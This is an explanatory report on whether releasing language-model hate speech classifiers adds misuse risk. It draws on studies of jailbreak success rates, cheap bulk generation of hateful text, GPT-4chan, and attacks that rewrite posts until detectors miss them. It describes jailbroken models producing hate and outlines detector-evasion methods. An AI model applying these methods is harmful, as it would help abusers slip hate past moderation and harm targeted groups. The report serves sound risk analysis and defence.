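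Taking away a detector's ability to write would therefore not prevent people from using it to direct another model's writing. Publishing a new detector adds to the risk only if its scores are more useful than those people can already get, and even then it mostly increases the share of the other model's output that is hateful. Access to a detector can also help someone write hateful text that the detector misses, whether or not it is a language model.

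## What a classifier adds to the models already available

A classifier that could write hateful text, or help another model write it, would do little new harm in English, because people can already get the same text easily elsewhere. In one 2026 project, public general-purpose models wrote more than 100,000 hateful texts at very low cost, and engineers have turned some of the same models into detectors. A new classifier is more likely to add risk by showing people which posts a platform's filter will miss, or by offering something that public models lack, such as training on hateful posts that nobody else has.

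### Comparing a release with what already exists

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for this comparison. It covers models whose weights anyone can download, from BERT to Llama 2. They call the quantity of interest marginal risk, which means the same as added risk. In rough terms, if H is the harm that people would do with a given set of tools,

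added risk = H(existing tools and the new model) − H(existing tools).

The framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm is possible without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily better defences could deal with the addition.
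6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The studies covered subjects such as disinformation, phishing and bioweapons, but not hate speech.

Their clearest example of considerable added risk is sexual images of real people made without consent. Image-editing software made such images possible long ago, but people can now fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person. Once someone shares the fine-tuned model, others need little skill to use it. A specialised version of a public model can therefore add risk if it does something the original didn't or makes a task much easier.

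Someone could misuse a hate speech classifier in three ways. They could make it write hate speech, use it to select or steer another model's text, or test posts against it until one gets through. The threat also depends on who is involved, because a lone harasser may need only a few dozen insults, while an organised campaign needs thousands of varied posts that survive moderation.

### Hateful text from general-purpose models

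*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily six general-purpose models produced hate. For each of 34 identity groups, the researchers used six simple prompts, three negative and three neutral or positive. They ran each prompt three times without a jailbreak and three times with each of two jailbreaks. Three of the researchers then labelled the resulting 1,836 replies per model by hand.

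The share of hateful replies was 9% without a jailbreak and 45% with one. Only half the prompts invited hostility, so 45% is slightly below the 50% that would result if all of those prompts, and no others, had produced hate.

In September 2026, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, published a replication with three more models. The table gives the share of each model's replies that counted as hateful, with and without jailbreaks combined:

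| Model | Shen and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 38% | 48% |
| Baichuan2 | 37% | 48% |
| Dolly2 | 30% | 47% |
| OPT | 17% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 0% |

The two older OpenAI models became much safer. Only one of the two jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5, and neither worked on GPT-4. OpenAI runs both models on its own servers, so it can change how they respond, but nobody can do that for the copies of Vicuna or OPT that people have already downloaded.

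Those downloadable models appear to have produced hateful replies more often than in the original study, even though Becker and colleagues used the same versions. The labelling probably explains part of the rise. Becker and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, label the replies. When they checked 900 of its labels by hand, they found that it had called 58 harmless replies hateful and missed only 19 hateful ones. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels on 36% of OPT's replies, mostly by calling harmless text hateful. The original researchers also counted far more refusals from these models, and Becker and colleagues could not find out why.

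The zeros show only that six simple prompts and two old jailbreaks no longer work on these models. In OpenAI's own test, gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers in 17.1% of long conversations about threatening hate. Its weights are also public, so people can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

Safer new models do little to make hateful text harder to generate while older ones remain online. Someone who wants such text will choose the most compliant model that writes well enough, and the Mistral model refused only six of its 1,836 requests.

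### Producing hate in bulk

Zhang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on scale. For PersonaHate, they gave eight general-purpose models the same 155,380 prompts, asking each to write in the voices of various fictional characters. The share of prompts that produced a usable reply ranged from 12.3% for Claude-3-Haiku to 99.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

A panel of six automated judges classified 109,788 of the replies as hateful. The five open models wrote about 95% of these in around 40 hours of GPU time, a rate of roughly 2,600 an hour. The three commercial models wrote the other 6,000 or so and accounted for the $120 in fees.

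The generated text was reasonably good. Human annotators took 59% of a sample for human writing and rated the sample's naturalness 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for real posts. In 2022, GPT-3's statements for ToxiGen were taken for human writing even more often, though in a different test.

Some of these generators are also the base models of detectors. The paper's table of generators lists the Llama model as Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned into a detector. Adl Zarabi and colleagues built one of their Danish detectors from the same version of Mistral that produced the most hate speech in the replication. As with the original Llama Guard, the base models rarely refused even before training on labels, at least in English, so that training had few refusals to weaken.

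### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan, from 2022, is the best-known case of a model being trained on hateful posts and then deployed publicly. It was trained on posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. Shen and colleagues recount that bots using the model made 15,000 posts in one day, about 10% of the platform's posts that day.

At the speed of the open models in PersonaHate, generating 15,000 hateful texts would take about six hours on one GPU. Writing the text is therefore not the main obstacle to a campaign of this size. The bots also needed somewhere to post, and an anonymous forum with few restrictions made that easy. A platform that requires accounts and employs moderators is a harder target, whichever model writes the posts.

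GPT-4chan learned to write such posts, whereas an ordinary detector trained on them would learn only to label them. GPT-4chan is therefore a closer precedent for a model like HateBERT, which learned to predict the words of banned communities. Users can get cruder results without training a model. Shen and colleagues found customised versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store that users had set up to produce hate.

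### Getting past the filters

Existing detectors catch much of the hate speech that language models write. In the 2025 test, a public detector called TweetHate had the highest F1, averaged over both labels, at 0.86. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.85 and Perspective API scored 0.82.

Scores were much lower on GPT-4's replies, at 0.66 for OpenAI's service and 0.62 for Perspective. Many of the additional errors were false alarms. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless replies, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless replies fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the classifiers missed more hate speech.

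Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. Shen and colleagues automatically altered hateful texts until a detector no longer flagged them, and their most effective method succeeded about 97% of the time. It needed many queries, which a platform might notice, so they trained a model to imitate the detector and tested the texts on that instead. This made the attack 13 to 21 times as efficient. Becker and colleagues confirmed the overall finding but think the original results were slightly too high. They also found OpenAI's newer moderation model slightly harder to evade.

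This is the clearest way that releasing a detector can add risk. If a platform uses a detector that anyone can download, an attacker doesn't have to build an imitation. The platform can reduce this risk by training the detector further on its own data, but the success of imitation detectors suggests that this would only slow attackers down.

Publishing one more detector may not help attackers much. Shen and colleagues found 62 hate speech detectors for English on Hugging Face, with almost 99,000 downloads in a month. The seven most popular accounted for 97% of those downloads. Attackers gain most from a new release if a large platform adopts it.

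### Better detectors from generated hate

The fifth step of the framework asks how defences might improve, and the models that write hate can help with that. The texts that Zhang and colleagues generated improved other models besides Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average F1 before and after training on them, over the same four tests, three made up of human-written posts and one of Shen and colleagues' machine-written replies:

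| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Detoxify (BERT version) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LFTW | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Qwen and Llama models had not been trained to detect hate speech, and the smallest scored so low at first that much of its gain probably came from learning to do the task at all. Detoxify, LFTW and Cardiff-RoBERTa were already detectors and improved less. Their largest gains were on the machine-written set, where LFTW rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but LFTW got slightly worse on two of the three human-written sets. Training an existing detector on generated hate apparently helps it most in recognising generated hate, which is the kind a misused model would produce.

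The method also works quickly. With only 540 generated examples about newer themes of hate speech, such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on those themes rose from 0.61 to 0.77. A defender can therefore respond to a new theme with the same public models that an abuser would use.

### Where a classifier could still add something

Almost all the evidence on existing models is about English. In a language that general-purpose models write badly, a classifier might in principle write better abuse than any model already available. Adl Zarabi and colleagues found in preliminary tests that all four of their base models could write some Danish, though not always fluently. But training on a few thousand labels would have done little to improve their Danish.

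A detector would be more worrying if its developers had first trained a next-word model on a large amount of text in the language. DaBERT, one of the encoders in the Danish study, was trained on 9.5 gigabytes of Danish, but encoders are poor at generating text. The four base models all date from 2024, and newer public models may produce better Danish, in which case a detector would add less. The study didn't measure hateful output, so how much a detector adds, if anything, is unknown.

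Hate speech detection may also be weaker in smaller languages. Becker and colleagues cite a benchmark for South-East Asian languages on which detectors repeatedly failed, especially on slang and implied hate. The same amount of generated abuse could therefore do more harm in these languages than in English.

Specialist training data could also make a difference. For PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the likely author of each of about 306,000 hostile posts from /pol/. When GPT-4o-mini wrote as these characters, 21.3% of its output was hateful, compared with 6.8% for characters from a general collection. Both figures are well above the 3.6% the paper reports for GPT-4o-mini overall, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

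Hateful source material evidently influences what a model writes, even when the model hasn't been trained on it. But Zhang and colleagues took their posts from a public archive covering three and a half years, so other people can use them with a general-purpose model, just as they can use HateBERT's Reddit posts. A detector is still an exception if it learned to write from posts that outsiders can't get.

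A classifier built from a private base model could add the most, but there is no clear example of a company releasing one. Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and the Danish detectors are all built from public base models. Even a much better private model might add little for short insults, since annotators already find the public models' output fairly natural. It could add more for long, persuasive propaganda.

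Training a model to classify hate speech might also weaken its refusals. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model gave slightly more unsafe answers about hate than gpt-oss-20b. It probably writes better than older models such as Vicuna and OPT, so it might suit someone who wants better prose but doesn't know how to fine-tune. Nobody has run the HateBench prompts on it, so it is not clear whether it would answer them. Even if it did, it would probably add little, because the Mistral model already answers nearly everything.

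These judgements rest on tests of how often models produce hate speech. None of the tests measured how much harm the text would do once posted, or whether real abusers find a classifier easier to use than the alternatives.

### What release terms can achieve

The licence that Adl Zarabi and colleagues chose bans evading detection as well as generating offensive content. But it covers their code and configurations, and anyone can download the base models without agreeing to it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers struggle to enforce such restrictions and that malicious users can ignore them. A ban is more likely to influence a company with a reputation to protect than an anonymous harasser.

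OpenAI, by contrast, released its larger classifier under a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to adapt the model and use it commercially. The download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, says that the model is intended for safety work and recommends the ordinary gpt-oss models for anything else. A stricter licence would have done little to prevent hateful writing, because the base model is also easy to get.

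Zhang and colleagues promise to set responsible-use terms and not to offer an unrestricted interface for generating hate. They are releasing their code, the selected characters and a representative part of the training set, but not all 791,000 texts. Withholding the rest makes it only modestly harder to train a model on hate speech, since someone with the code could produce a similar collection for about $120 and 40 hours of GPU time.

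Researchers who share their material only on request can find out who wants it and why. Becker and colleagues share their data and code this way through Zenodo, a research archive. The restriction works only as long as the people who get the files don't pass them on. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first Llama model, released in March 2023, to show that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce. Once copies of the weights circulate, the developer can't recall them.

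Giving outsiders only the classifier's scores is the one option that reliably stops them from turning it into a text generator. It also lets the provider watch for suspicious use, block accounts and fix weaknesses. Outsiders can still use the scores to filter another model's output, or train an imitation of the classifier to help them evade it.

Offering a classifier only as a hosted service also creates problems for researchers and other users. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the original test, which makes their results harder to compare with the original ones. Users will also lose access to Perspective when it closes at the end of December, whereas they could have kept a downloaded model.

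### The benefits of openness

Kapoor and colleagues stress that their framework measures only risk, which isn't enough to decide whether a developer should release a model. Openness has substantial benefits for hate speech detection. Definitions of hate differ, and an open detector lets a community apply its own instead of a large company's. A small forum can run the detector on its own computers and keep its members' private messages there. Outside researchers, including members of the groups hate speech targets, can look for errors the developers missed.

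Openness also helps languages that commercial services may neglect. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) lists public detectors for Arabic, Indonesian, Turkish, Bengali, Tamil and several other languages. Most appear from their names to be BERT-style encoders, so they are unlikely to be much use for generating text. In Danish, Adl Zarabi and colleagues fine-tuned a public model and reached an F1 of 0.62 on offensive comments, compared with 0.48 for the best earlier system, although they used a different split of the data.

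A developer who wants these benefits but worries about misuse can publish an encoder if it only needs to label text. This removes most of the concern about generation, with little loss of accuracy. The small encoder that Zhang and colleagues trained detects hate about as well as their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. It can check 520 texts a second on one GPU and would write very poorly. But it can't explain its decisions or follow a new written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard can, so developers who need those features have a reason to release a language model.
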